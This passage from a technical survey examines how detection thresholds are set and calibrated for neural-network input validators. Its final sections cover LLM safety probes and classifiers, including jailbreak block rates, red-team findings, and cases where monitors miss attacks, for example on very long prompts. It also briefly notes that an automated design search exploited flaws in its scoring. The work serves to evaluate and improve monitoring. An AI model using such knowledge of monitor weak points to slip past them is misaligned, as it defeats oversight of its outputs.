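A bad threshold probably explains part of DISSECTOR's result, especially on MNIST. Xiao and colleagues chose the thresholds on held-out images, where the deviating inputs were ordinary mistakes. ConvNet misclassifies only 0.6% of digits, so the threshold with the highest F1 had to raise few alarms. In the adversarial test, the subject model was wrong on about half of the images, so a threshold set by the likelihood-ratio rule would raise many more. On model A, the threshold with the highest F1 for 1% deviating inputs gives an F1 of 80% when half the inputs deviate, while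 a threshold chosen for that share would give 91%.

But DISSECTOR also ranked these images less well than its published AUC implies. On Fashion-MNIST with RobOT, it flagged 11.8% of normal images and missed 46.3% of adversarial ones. As with InputReflector, multiplying the two rates gives the smallest possible share of wrongly ranked pairs, here 5.4%, so the AUC was at most 94.6%. The same calculation gives upper limits between 94.6% and 97.5% for all eight tests on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. These are well below the average of 99.83% that Wang and colleagues report for adversarial inputs, and changing the threshold can't close that gap.

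The claim that SelfChecker++ tolerates different thresholds also goes beyond what the experiment tested. SelfChecker++ did well on these attacks with one setting per dataset, but Xiao and colleagues didn't vary the threshold and measure the effect, so we don't know whether other settings would have worked.

On Fashion-MNIST with ConvNet, DISSECTOR's false-alarm rate rose from 4.0% in the first test to at least 11.0% in the second. SelfChecker's rose from 0.5% to more than 7%, although its vote still used a cut-off of one half. These increases are unexplained, which adds to the uncertainty. The networks or the normal images probably changed between the tests, as well as the threshold.

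Xiao and colleagues designed SelfChecker++ and wrote their own version of DISSECTOR's sub-models, so they were evaluating a rival to their own method. However, they used four attacks, and they say that Wang and colleagues used only one tool. The two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other, because Wang and colleagues tested different models and attacks. Tests in which attackers don't know about the validator also overstate the protection it gives.

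## Ways of setting the threshold from data

Most validators come with a rule for computing the threshold from data. Some rules need only normal inputs, while others also need examples of deviating inputs. Only some rules control the false-alarm rate.

### A multiple of the mean normal score

SaneDL has the simplest rule. Each of its autoencoders has a threshold equal to $\delta$ times the mean reconstruction error on the $m$ training inputs:

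$$t=\delta\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}s_j$$

Lu and colleagues recommend a $\delta$ between 2 and 4. The rule takes one pass through the training data and needs no deviating inputs.

This method is weak because the mean doesn't show how widely the scores spread. The table gives one autoencoder's false-alarm rate, assuming its errors on normal inputs follow a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for quantities that can't be negative.

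| Standard deviation of normal errors | $\delta=2$ | $\delta=3$ | $\delta=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the mean | 13.5% | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| Half the mean | 4.2% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| A quarter of the mean | 0.07% | Almost none | Almost none |

The same $\delta$ can therefore produce very different false-alarm rates at two layers of one network. Without an assumption about the distribution, the only guarantee comes from Markov's inequality, by which at most $1/\delta$ of non-negative scores can reach $\delta$ times their mean. That allows up to 50% false alarms for $\delta=2$ and 25% for $\delta=4$. The guarantee covers only the training inputs. The autoencoder has learned to reproduce these, so new normal inputs will usually have somewhat larger errors.

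Counting in standard deviations takes the spread into account. Marhaba (2022), in *Analysis of CNN Computational Profile Likelihood on Adversarial Attacks and Affine Transformations*, does this for clothing classifiers, with a separate threshold for each class. The deviation score measures how improbable an image's activations are, judging by the training images of the class that the network predicts. An image raises an alarm if its score is too many standard deviations above the class average. (The printed formula leaves out the step of subtracting the average, presumably by mistake.)

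A threshold of 1.5 standard deviations would give 6.7% false alarms if the distributions were normal. Marhaba found that they were not, and for an arbitrary distribution the rate could be as high as 31%. Marhaba reports that the method filtered out up to 70–90% of misclassifications, often without rejecting many correct answers.

Marhaba compares thresholds by the share of images that do "no harm", which includes every rejected image and every accepted image that the network labels correctly. A threshold that rejected everything would score 100%, so this measure alone is not enough to choose a threshold.

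### A fitted distribution cut at a chosen rate

SelfOracle's user chooses a false-alarm rate $\varepsilon$ instead of a multiple. The tool fits a gamma distribution to the reconstruction errors of normal frames and places the threshold where the area under the curve to its right equals $\varepsilon$:

$$\int_t^\infty f(s)\,ds=\varepsilon$$

Stocco and colleagues chose the gamma distribution because the score is an average of squared pixel errors. If each pixel's error follows a normal distribution, that average roughly follows a gamma distribution. It would do so exactly if the errors were also independent and equally variable, but errors in neighbouring pixels tend to be correlated.

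Like SaneDL's rule, this one needs only normal data, and it also uses errors on the training frames. Its advantage is that the user can ask for a very low false-alarm rate without a very large number of frames. Stocco and colleagues suggest rates such as 0.1% and 0.01%, because a car's camera produces 10 to 12 frames per second and higher rates would cause constant false alarms. Even a rate of 0.1% would produce a false alarm about every minute and a half.

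Whether a threshold achieves such a low rate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. Suppose the errors on normal frames follow a lognormal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A gamma curve with the same mean and standard deviation looks similar but has a shorter tail. For a 5% target, it gives a threshold of 1.94, where the true rate is 5.1%. For a 0.01% target, it gives a threshold of 3.98, where the true rate is 0.08%, eight times the target. A thousand normal frames would be unlikely to reveal the problem, because on average fewer than one of them would exceed that threshold.

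A fit can also work for one network and fail for another. Liu and colleagues tested whether the robustness radii of correctly classified images follow a bell curve in each of 34 networks. They report that 25 networks passed and 9 failed, using a p-value of 0.05 as the limit. But their list of p-values has 12 below 0.05 and 9 below 0.01, so they seem to have used 0.01 instead. They tested 100 images per network, which is too few to check the extreme tail, even for the networks that passed.

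### The best F1 on labelled examples

Dola and colleagues set DAIV's threshold using normal images and a second dataset that stands in for invalid ones. They compute validity scores for both, try a range of thresholds across those scores, and keep the one with the highest F1. They require the second dataset's images to be the same size as the normal ones and to share no categories with them.

Riccio and Tonella call the choice of this dataset critical and warn that overlap between the two distributions leads to many false alarms. To illustrate how much the choice matters, suppose that normal images have validity scores of 10 ± 1, following a bell curve, and that there are as many invalid images as normal ones.

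| Invalid dataset | Threshold with the best F1 | F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different, scores of 0 ± 1 | 5.0 | Almost 100% | Almost none |
| Similar, scores of 8 ± 1 | 9.2 | 84% | 21% |

The validator looks excellent on the first dataset, but at a threshold of 5.0 it would detect only about one in 700 of the similar invalid images. That dataset also hardly narrows the choice of threshold, since any value from 3 to 7 gives an F1 above 99.9%. The validator would detect 16% of the similar images at 7 and almost none at 3. Dola and colleagues' requirement that the categories be unrelated avoids the overlap but makes this problem more likely.

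The relative sizes of the two datasets matter too, because F1 depends on how common invalid inputs are. Dola and colleagues used standard test sets. Half of the images for the digit validator were invalid, and 28% of those for the house-number validator. These shares are unrelated to how many invalid images a test generator produces.

Marhaba also tries a rule that doesn't depend on the relative numbers of training and altered images. It sets the threshold so that the same share of each falls on the correct side. The result still depends on the choice of alterations.

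### InputReflector's two cut-offs

InputReflector separates normal, altered and foreign images with two cut-offs, $K_{\text{in}}$ and $K_{\text{out}}$, on the distance to the nearest training image. *Generalizing Neural Networks by Reflecting Deviating Data in Production* chooses both cut-offs using held-out images but doesn't give a formula. Held-out images matter here because each training image is its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero.

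One plausible procedure would use percentiles. Suppose 95% of normal held-out images lie within 1.2 of a training image, and 95% of their blurred copies lie within 3.8. With $K_{\text{in}}$ set to 1.2 and $K_{\text{out}}$ to 3.8, the validator would accept a new image at a distance of 0.9, replace the answer for one at 2.5 and reject one at 5.

A designer could tolerate more false alarms at $K_{\text{in}}$ than at $K_{\text{out}}$, because a normal image slightly above $K_{\text{in}}$ still gets an answer, while one above $K_{\text{out}}$ gets none. The answer given above $K_{\text{in}}$ is taken from a similar training image and is often right.

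$K_{\text{out}}$ has to lie beyond altered images that are still recognisable, so it can't be set from normal images alone. If the altered examples used to set it are all blurred, $K_{\text{out}}$ may be wrong for images altered in another way.

### Does a majority vote remove the threshold?

SelfChecker uses the same cut-off, one half, for every network. Its vote removes one difficulty in setting a threshold, because it uses only the order of a layer's densities and so doesn't change with their scale.

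The choice of layers determines how readily the vote raises an alarm. Suppose that each layer disagrees with the subject model on 10% of correctly classified images and 60% of misclassified ones, independently of the other layers, and that a tie raises an alarm, as in the algorithms of Xiao and colleagues.

| Layers in the vote | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 60% |
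| 2 | 19.0% | 84% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 65% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 82% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 68% |

The false-alarm rate varies twentyfold even though the cut-off is always one half. With two layers, one disagreement triggers an alarm, while with five it takes three.

SelfChecker's layer search picks the combination of layers with the highest F1 on held-out images. F1 is highest with four layers if half of those images are misclassified and with five if only 1% are, in which case the vote raises far fewer false alarms. A threshold chosen by F1 would behave the same way, so the search in effect sets a threshold. It also needs labelled errors for every predicted class. Real layers are not independent and some are much better than others, which gives the search even more influence.

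SelfChecker uses an explicit threshold when it monitors a steering network. Xiao and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to the steering errors on held-out frames and label the largest 5% as anomalies. They use the same 5% to set the limit below which a layer's density counts as abnormal, so this percentage determines both when SelfChecker raises an alarm and which alarms count as correct.

### Conformal calibration

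A simpler way to control false alarms is to use the normal scores themselves, without fitting a curve. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold from the highest false-alarm rate that the application can tolerate. For their seven-layer digit classifier, they measured these rejection rates on 100 randomly chosen images of each kind:

| Threshold on the robustness radius | Correctly classified images rejected | Misclassified images rejected |
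|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 1% | 69% |
| 0.010 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.012 | 7% | 90% |
| 0.014 | 16% | 95% |

A user who can tolerate 5% false alarms would choose a threshold of 0.010. This leaves open how well a false-alarm rate measured on 100 images applies to the next image.

Conformal calibration answers it by comparing ranks. Let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be the deviation scores of $n$ normal held-out inputs, and $s(x)$ the score of a new input. The conformal p-value is

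$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_i\ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

where # stands for "the number of". The validator raises an alarm if $p(x)\le\alpha$, the chosen false-alarm rate. With 999 held-out inputs and a target of 5%, this happens when at most 49 held-out scores are as high as the new one. The cut-off is therefore the 950th smallest held-out score, and anything above it raises an alarm.

The proof requires the new normal input to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, which means that every order of the 1,000 inputs is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. If there are no ties, the new input's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It exceeds the 950th smallest held-out score only if it has one of the 50 highest ranks, so the chance of a false alarm is exactly 5%. Ties can only lower this chance.

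The argument holds for any shape of distribution and any quality of validator. A validator that gave every input a random score would also have a 5% false-alarm rate, but it would detect only 5% of deviating inputs. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) compares the procedure to an ordinary hypothesis test, in which strict control of false alarms often makes real deviations harder to detect. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which applies standard conformal calibration to a phishing detector, notes that calibration doesn't improve the ordering of the scores and that the p-value is not the probability of phishing.

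A very low target false-alarm rate requires a lot of normal data. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a 5% target needs at least 19 held-out normal inputs and a 0.01% target needs 9,999. With fewer, the validator can never raise an alarm. SelfOracle's gamma curve still gives a threshold in that case, but only by extrapolating.

### What the guarantee averages over

The 5% is an average over all the held-out sets that somebody might have collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) distinguishes this from a stronger guarantee for the particular held-out set in use. If the inputs are independent, the true false-alarm rate of a single calibrated validator will lie in the following range 95% of the time:

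| Normal held-out inputs | True false-alarm rate for a 5% target |
|---|---|
| 99 | 1.7% to 10.0% |
| 999 | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 9,999 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

A stricter cut-off can give the stronger guarantee. With 999 inputs, using the 961st smallest score instead of the 950th keeps the true rate at or below 5% for about 95% of held-out sets. The average rate drops to 3.9%, and the validator detects somewhat fewer deviating inputs.

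*Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) uses a conformal cut-off to reject requests outside a generative model's range, and describes the rate of false rejections as controlled exactly at the chosen level $\alpha$. This claim is too strong, because the rate obtained with any single held-out set of $n$ examples can differ from $\alpha$. Even the average rate over many such sets equals $\alpha$ only if $(n+1)\alpha$ is a whole number and no scores are tied.

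The 5% is also an average over all normal inputs. If shirts and trousers are equally common, a validator could flag 0.5% of normal shirts and 9.5% of normal trousers and still meet the target. Setting a separate threshold for each class would prevent this, but each class would then need its own held-out set.

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in use. Held-out frames recorded in sunshine are not exchangeable with normal frames recorded in rain, so the false-alarm rate in rain could be much higher than 5%. The guarantee can also fail if somebody used the same held-out inputs to choose layers or weights. Those inputs may then have lower scores than new normal inputs, which would make the cut-off too low. Using a separate calibration set avoids this.

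### Whole runs and large batches

A false-alarm rate of 5% per input is usually too high for a robot that checks its state many times during a task. If the checks were independent, 99.4% of successful runs with 100 checks would have at least one false alarm.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates on complete successful runs instead. Its deviation score never decreases during a run, so if the score crosses the threshold at any point, the final score is also above it. The threshold can therefore be set from the final scores of held-out runs, and the chance of any false alarm during a new successful run is at most the chosen rate. A score that goes up and down would also work if its maximum over each run were used for calibration. Each run counts as only one held-out example, so a 5% target needs at least 19 successful runs.

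*Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses a threshold that changes over time, because normal scores may rise at certain stages of a task. The system averages the scores of normal runs at each moment and measures each run's largest distance from this average. A high percentile of these distances sets how far a new run may stray from the average before raising an alarm. This method needs no manual tuning for each task and no examples of failure.

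*Robot-WATCHDOG* uses the ordinary percentile, without the conformal correction that counts the new run as one of the $n+1$ runs, so it describes its false-alarm rate as approximate. The correction matters most when there are few runs. With 20 runs, the ordinary 95th percentile is about the second-largest value, which a new run would exceed with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. The corrected rule uses the largest value, which lowers the probability to 1/21, or 4.8%.

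Other recent work deals with large batches, where users may care more about what share of the alarms are false. In the example of model A, 10,000 inputs produced 583 alarms at a 5% false-alarm rate. The user can't tell which alarms are false, but would expect at most about 500 false ones (5% of 10,000), so up to about 86% of the alarms could be false. The true share was 85%.

*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) turns this idea into a formal upper bound, which has to allow for an unlucky batch with more false alarms than expected. The bound holds for all cut-offs at once, so a user can look at the results for several cut-offs before choosing one without invalidating the bound. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2026) gives each input a weight that depends on the data, so the limit on the p-value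 is looser for some inputs than for others.

In both settings, alarms on different inputs are dependent because every p-value uses the same held-out scores. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* warns that this dependence can invalidate some common procedures for testing many inputs together.

### Thresholds updated from human feedback

A threshold set on normal data alone may miss most deviating inputs. According to *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024), researchers usually choose a threshold that accepts, for example, 95% of normal inputs. On the OpenOOD benchmark, such a threshold can also accept between 60% and 96% of deviating inputs. (The paper calls these missed inputs "false positives", but they are not false alarms.) The paper proposes asking experts to label some inputs during use and adjusting the threshold to keep the share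 of missed inputs below a limit, with as little human work as possible.

Labels are biased if they come only from a person checking each alarm. In the example of model A with 1% deviating inputs, the person would see 88 correct alarms and 495 false ones, but not the 12 missed inputs. The labels would allow a good estimate of precision but no estimate of the detection rate. They would also create constant pressure to raise fewer alarms, because the person would see every false alarm that a looser threshold would prevent but none of the misses it would add.

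The remedy is to label some unflagged inputs too. If an unflagged input $i$ has a probability $q_i$ of going to a person, each deviating input found this way counts as $1/q_i$ misses:

$$\text{estimated misses}=\sum_{i\,\text{ labelled, unflagged, deviating}}\frac{1}{q_i}$$

This weighting, called importance sampling, makes the estimate correct on average, but the estimate can still be very noisy when deviating inputs are rare. If people label a random tenth of model A's 9,417 unflagged inputs, they will find 1.2 of the 12 misses on average and have a 28% chance of finding none.

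Most misses probably have scores near the threshold, so sampling more heavily there helps. Suppose 10 of the 12 misses are among the 1,000 unflagged inputs closest to the threshold. Labelling half of those inputs and one in twenty of the rest takes 921 labels instead of 942 and reduces the estimate's standard deviation from 10.4 misses to 6.9.

Updating the threshold repeatedly causes a further problem. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is wrong one time in twenty, so a system that checks it after every new label will eventually act on a wrong one. *ASAT* (2025) instead uses confidence sequences, which are designed so that, with a chosen probability, every interval in the sequence is correct. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones, so the system is slower to relax its threshold. *ASAT* also uses the labels to update the deviation score, so its intervals have to remain valid while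 both the score and the threshold change.

*ASAT*'s guarantee assumes that the expert labels are right and that the mix of inputs stays the same. The paper suggests detecting any shift in the mix and starting again, which would require new labels. It deals with inputs from new classes and leaves changes such as noise or lower resolution to future work.

Some systems adapt without human labels, but they risk learning from inputs they have misjudged. Liu and colleagues tested a version of their validator that keeps the last 50 inputs it has accepted. It accepts a new input if that input's robustness radius is above 0.014, or if adding the input does not make the distribution of the 50 radii much less like a bell curve.

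Liu and colleagues tested the validator on 100 correctly classified digits, one misclassified digit and 400 adversarial ones. The fixed threshold of 0.014 alone rejected the misclassified digit and all the adversarial ones, but also 13 correctly classified ones. With the second condition added and the digits arriving one group after another, the validator rejected only 3 correctly classified digits and accepted no adversarial ones. When the digits arrived in random order, it rejected 5 correctly classified digits on average and apparently accepted 28 adversarial ones. Liu and colleagues say they have no method for choosing the two limits in this rule.

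### Is a chosen false-alarm rate a universal threshold?

A target such as 5% is arguably already a universal threshold, at least on the p-value. The same limit of 0.05 applies to every validator, network and dataset, and conformal calibration guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of normal inputs trigger an alarm.

The rule needs a new set of normal scores for each combination of network and data. A false-alarm target of 5% requires a cut-off on the validity score of 0.818 for model A and 0.586 for model B. Someone who applied the same p-value limit to model B but reused model A's held-out scores would be using model A's cut-off, and would flag three quarters of model B's normal inputs.

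Setting a target false-alarm rate does not fix the detection rate, which is 88% for model A and 72% for model B. The range is much wider on OpenOOD. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* cites cases there in which thresholds with a 5% false-alarm rate detected only 4% to 40% of deviating inputs.

The best target false-alarm rate, like the best threshold, depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and on the share of inputs that deviate. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the best rate for model A is 4.8% when half of all inputs deviate, but only 0.05% when 1% do. A fixed target of 5% would be a hundred times too high in the second case.

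## Validators attached to large language models

A large language model can also have a validator, which scores each request (the prompt) or the model's reply. Some are probes, small classifiers that read the language model's internal activations, and others are separate models that read the text.

Unlike the validators in earlier sections, most validators attached to large language models learn from labelled examples of an unwanted category, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. A deviation detector such as SelfOracle learns only what is normal. A detector of this kind should flag a cooking recipe sent to a model that summarises news, which is unfamiliar but harmless. It may miss a request for dangerous instructions written in ordinary English, which a classifier of harmful prompts should flag.

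### Unfamiliar prompts

The recipe example comes from *AP-OOD* (2026), which detects unfamiliar inputs to models that summarise or translate. These models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually have no classifier output layer, so scores like DISSECTOR's, which compare class probabilities, don't apply directly.

A prompt produces a list of activations for every token, and the detector has to combine these lists into one score. A plain average can hide the difference between a normal prompt and an unfamiliar one. Suppose each token has a single activation, and a normal prompt gives 0.5 and 0.5 while an unfamiliar one gives 0 and 1. Both average 0.5. If the larger activation counts three times as much as the smaller one, the unfamiliar prompt gets 0.75 and the normal one still gets 0.5. *AP-OOD* uses attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights depend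 on the tokens. The method can learn from normal text alone or also use examples of unfamiliar text, and the paper reports better detection in summarisation and translation.

*Trust The Typical* (2026) applies deviation detection to harmful prompts. It trains a detector on safe prompts only, which avoids collecting harmful examples, and reports that the detector carries over to more than 14 languages. The method works only if harmful prompts look different from safe ones. That is doubtful for cyberattacks, where harmful requests closely resemble common questions about defending a system. A harmless request on a new topic could also raise a false alarm.

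### Three validators trained on labelled examples

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained a probe to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed for its Gemini models to detect help with cyberattacks.

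Like one of DISSECTOR's sub-models, a probe adds a small trained output to a frozen network. But it learns a new task instead of the subject model's own. In McKenzie and colleagues' preferred design, let $h_j$ be the activations for token $j$. The score is

$$f=\sum_j a_j\,(v\cdot h_j),\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{q\cdot h_j}}{\sum_k e^{q\cdot h_k}}$$

The probe has two lists of 8,192 weights each, $v$ and $q$, which are learned in training. The list $v$ scores each token, and $q$ determines how much that token counts. The language model has already computed the activations to write its reply, so the probe adds about 16,000 operations per token. A separate text classifier with eight billion parameters needs about 16 billion per token.

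| | High-stakes probe | Constitutional Classifiers++ | Gemini probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject model | Llama-3.3-70B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Training data | About 8,000 messages written by GPT-4o | Mostly text that a model generated from written rules | 3,175 prompts, including attacks that security experts labelled |
| Layers read | Layer 31 of 80 | All | One, halfway through |
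| Added compute | About a millionth of an 8-billion-parameter text classifier's | 3.5% of what the previous system added | Less than a ten-thousandth of a prompted language model's |
| False alarms | 1%, fixed for the test | At most 0.05% of real traffic | 0.7% of short everyday prompts |
| Detection rate | 43% | Not given as a rate | 91% of short attacks |

The detection rates aren't comparable, because each validator looks for something different at a different false-alarm rate.

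The high-stakes probe has a mean AUC of 91.6% over six test sets, but at a 1% false alarm rate it misses more than half of the high-stakes conversations. The best language model that McKenzie and colleagues tested as a monitor detected 55% of them. The test sets were easier than real use, because half of the conversations in each were high-stakes and the researchers had removed ambiguous cases. If 1% of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would raise 43 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

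McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using the probe as a first filter, with a higher false-alarm rate, followed by a check that uses more compute. In their experiments, they sent the conversations that scored closest to the median to a larger model and averaged the two scores. They used the median because the probe's probabilities were too low on most test sets, by varying amounts, so a fixed cut-off of 0.5 would have had a different meaning on each.

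### Anthropic's two thresholds

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first version, which used one language model to read prompts and another to read replies. The researchers tried combinations of the two thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training, while staying within three limits on false alarms. The limits allowed at most 5% false alarms on single prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and at most half a percentage point of extra refusals on its longer conversations. The third limit applied to OR-Bench, a test of unnecessary refusals.

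With the classifiers, the model blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds excluded from training, compared with 14% without them. The refusal rate on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the 5,000 conversations sampled, and computation rose by 23.7%.

The 2026 system runs a linear probe on every exchange. If the probe's score exceeds a first threshold, a fine-tuned language model also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

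$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −3, the combined score is −0.25. With a second threshold of 0, the exchange would continue despite the probe's positive score.

The first threshold can be loose, because a false alarm there only uses some extra computing. In a month-long shadow deployment on real traffic, where the system's verdicts did not affect users, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. The system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, or roughly one in 110 of those escalated.

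Cunningham and colleagues contrast their new system's 0.05% with Sharma and colleagues' 0.38%. This makes the improvement look larger than it does in their own comparison, where their version of the earlier design refused 0.073% of traffic and a single classifier refused 0.038%. The new system's main advantage is that it needs only about a fortieth of the single classifier's computing.

Its detection rate is harder to establish. People paid to find weaknesses found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, but that count doesn't give the share of harmful exchanges that the system detects. On about 7,000 stored attempts, the probe alone let 1.4% succeed with a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat. Many attempts would fail even without a validator, so the probe didn't necessarily detect the other 98.6%. If 14% would have succeeded without the probe, as in a sample from Sharma and colleagues'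 tests, it would have stopped 90% of those.

### A threshold from weighted errors

Kramár and colleagues put a price on each kind of mistake. If $e_i(\tau)$ is the error rate on the $i$th validation set at threshold $\tau$, they choose

$$\tau^*=\arg\min_\tau\frac{\sum_i w_i\,e_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weight $w_i$ is 50 for false alarms on everyday prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. A drop of 0.1 percentage points in false alarms on one set of everyday prompts therefore offsets a rise of one percentage point in misses on one set of attacks.

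They first gave missed attacks a weight of 1 and changed it after seeing very high miss rates. For the probe they selected, the two settings gave these error rates:

| | Weight of 1 for misses | Weight of 5 for misses |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, short everyday prompts | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, long everyday prompts | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Missed short attacks | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Missed long attacks | 10.0% | 3.0% |

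The weights used may differ from those stated. Weighting misses by 2 reproduces the paper's overall test errors from its separate error rates, but weighting them by 5 does not.

A single threshold also produced very different error rates on different kinds of prompt. At the setting in the right-hand column, the probe flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, almost ten times its rate on everyday prompts. Its miss rate ranged from 2% to 42% depending on the kind of attack.

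Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model, which decides only when the probe's score lies between two thresholds. One such combination had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, the uncertainty ranges mostly overlap, and the comparison is somewhat optimistic because it came from trying thresholds on the test data.

### The hand work that remains

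A language model can write thousands of training examples in a few hours, but people still have to specify what it should write and check the results. When McKenzie and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, a few words distinguished the two groups. They then had it invent pairs of situations from lists of topics, user roles and possible harms, and write messages for each situation in a specified tone, style, length and language. GPT-4o also rated the messages, and the researchers discarded those with middling or uncertain ratings.

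They also removed messages containing the most revealing words, but a classifier that only counted words could still label 88.9% of the training data correctly. The probe seems to have learned some of these shortcuts, since it flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit and stopped flagging it when the word "emergency" was removed. People also checked samples of GPT-4o's labels by hand. Agreement was generally high but lowest on a set of prompts where the stakes were hard to judge.

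Much of the manual work on Anthropic's classifiers is writing the constitution, a set of rules that lists permitted and restricted topics. Sharma and colleagues found that the permitted topics were essential for limiting false alarms. An early version that favoured detection refused about 44% of real traffic. With a longer list of permitted topics, more varied training data and new thresholds, refusals under the same general subject fell to about 1.74%. The researchers also changed the underlying classifier model, so the improvement can't be credited to the rules alone.

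Security experts had to collect and label attacks, and the harmless questions that resemble them, for the Gemini probes. AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps the best versions, automated part of the design work by trying about 2,500 probe designs. The best had a test error of 2.53%, compared with 2.64% for the selected hand-designed probe, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers still had to build the test environment and repair it when the search exploited flaws in the scoring.

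Choosing which layers a validator should read has become easier than it was for image classifiers. McKenzie and colleagues compared layers by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. Kramár and colleagues used the middle layer. Cunningham and colleagues read every layer, which worked best in their tests.

### Prompt length

Kramár and colleagues' probes are the clearest example of how a threshold can fail when the prompts change. The researchers trained most of the probes and chose all the thresholds on shorter prompts, then tested them on prompts that included large amounts of computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

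| How the probe combines tokens | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Sum of 20 maximum scores | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Highest average over any 10 neighbouring tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Attention-weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

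The average token score falls when the relevant tokens make up a smaller share of the prompt. If 50 relevant tokens score 2 each and the other 950 score −1, the average is −0.85.

Using the maximum token score has the opposite problem, because each extra token adds a chance of a false alarm, as each extra check does during a robot's task. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of causing a false alarm.

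Averaging over each group of ten neighbouring tokens and taking the highest average reduces both problems. The rest of the prompt no longer dilutes the relevant tokens, and one stray token is less likely to raise an alarm. Training on long prompts worked about as well but required 22 times the resources.

McKenzie and colleagues found that message length had no significant effect on their probe's accuracy. Their messages ranged from about 20 to about 200 words, so this result is little evidence of how the probe would perform on prompts thousands of times longer.

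### New data, languages and models

A threshold's false-alarm rate also varies between collections of ordinary prompts. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat, another collection of real conversations. With 10,000 prompts, chance can't explain a difference that large. Getting back to 1% required thresholds that were harder to trigger, and one monitor then missed 283 of 344 test requests instead of 261.

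Anthropic's refusal rates shifted in the other direction. Two of the systems Cunningham and colleagues compared refused 0.1% of WildChat but, at the same thresholds, only 0.073% and 0.038% of real traffic.

Such low targets are also hard to calibrate precisely. With 10,000 conversations, a threshold for 0.1% depends on roughly the ten highest scores. By the conformal calculation in the previous section, the true rate would lie between about 0.05% and 0.17%, even if the new conversations came from the same source.

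The false-alarm rates of ready-made text classifiers also vary widely between datasets. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, on several public datasets. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.4% to 9.2% on prompts and from 3.5% to 35.3% on replies. Some of this variation may arise because the datasets' labels define harm differently.

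*Safety-Flag* (2026) ran several classifiers on the same items. ShieldGemma had a false alarm rate of 3.8% and missed 50.2% of harmful items, while WildGuard had a false alarm rate of 13.1% and missed 10.9%. An organisation that switched from ShieldGemma to WildGuard without adjusting the threshold would get more than three times as many false alarms.

There is less evidence on language. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe on messages in one language and tested it on others (English, French, German and Hindi), and found no significant effect on accuracy. But GPT-4o had written all the messages, and accuracy on such data doesn't show whether a threshold for 1% false alarms would hold. After filtering, WildChat is 46% English and LMSYS-Chat is 79%, but they differ in other ways too, so language may not be why those thresholds moved.

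Like other validators that read activations, a probe needs rebuilding for each new subject model. McKenzie and colleagues repeated the layer selection and probe training for two more models and obtained mean AUCs of 88.7% on Llama-3.1-8B and 91.3% on Gemma-3-27B, close to the original 91.6%. The method worked on these models too, but each probe needs its own threshold.

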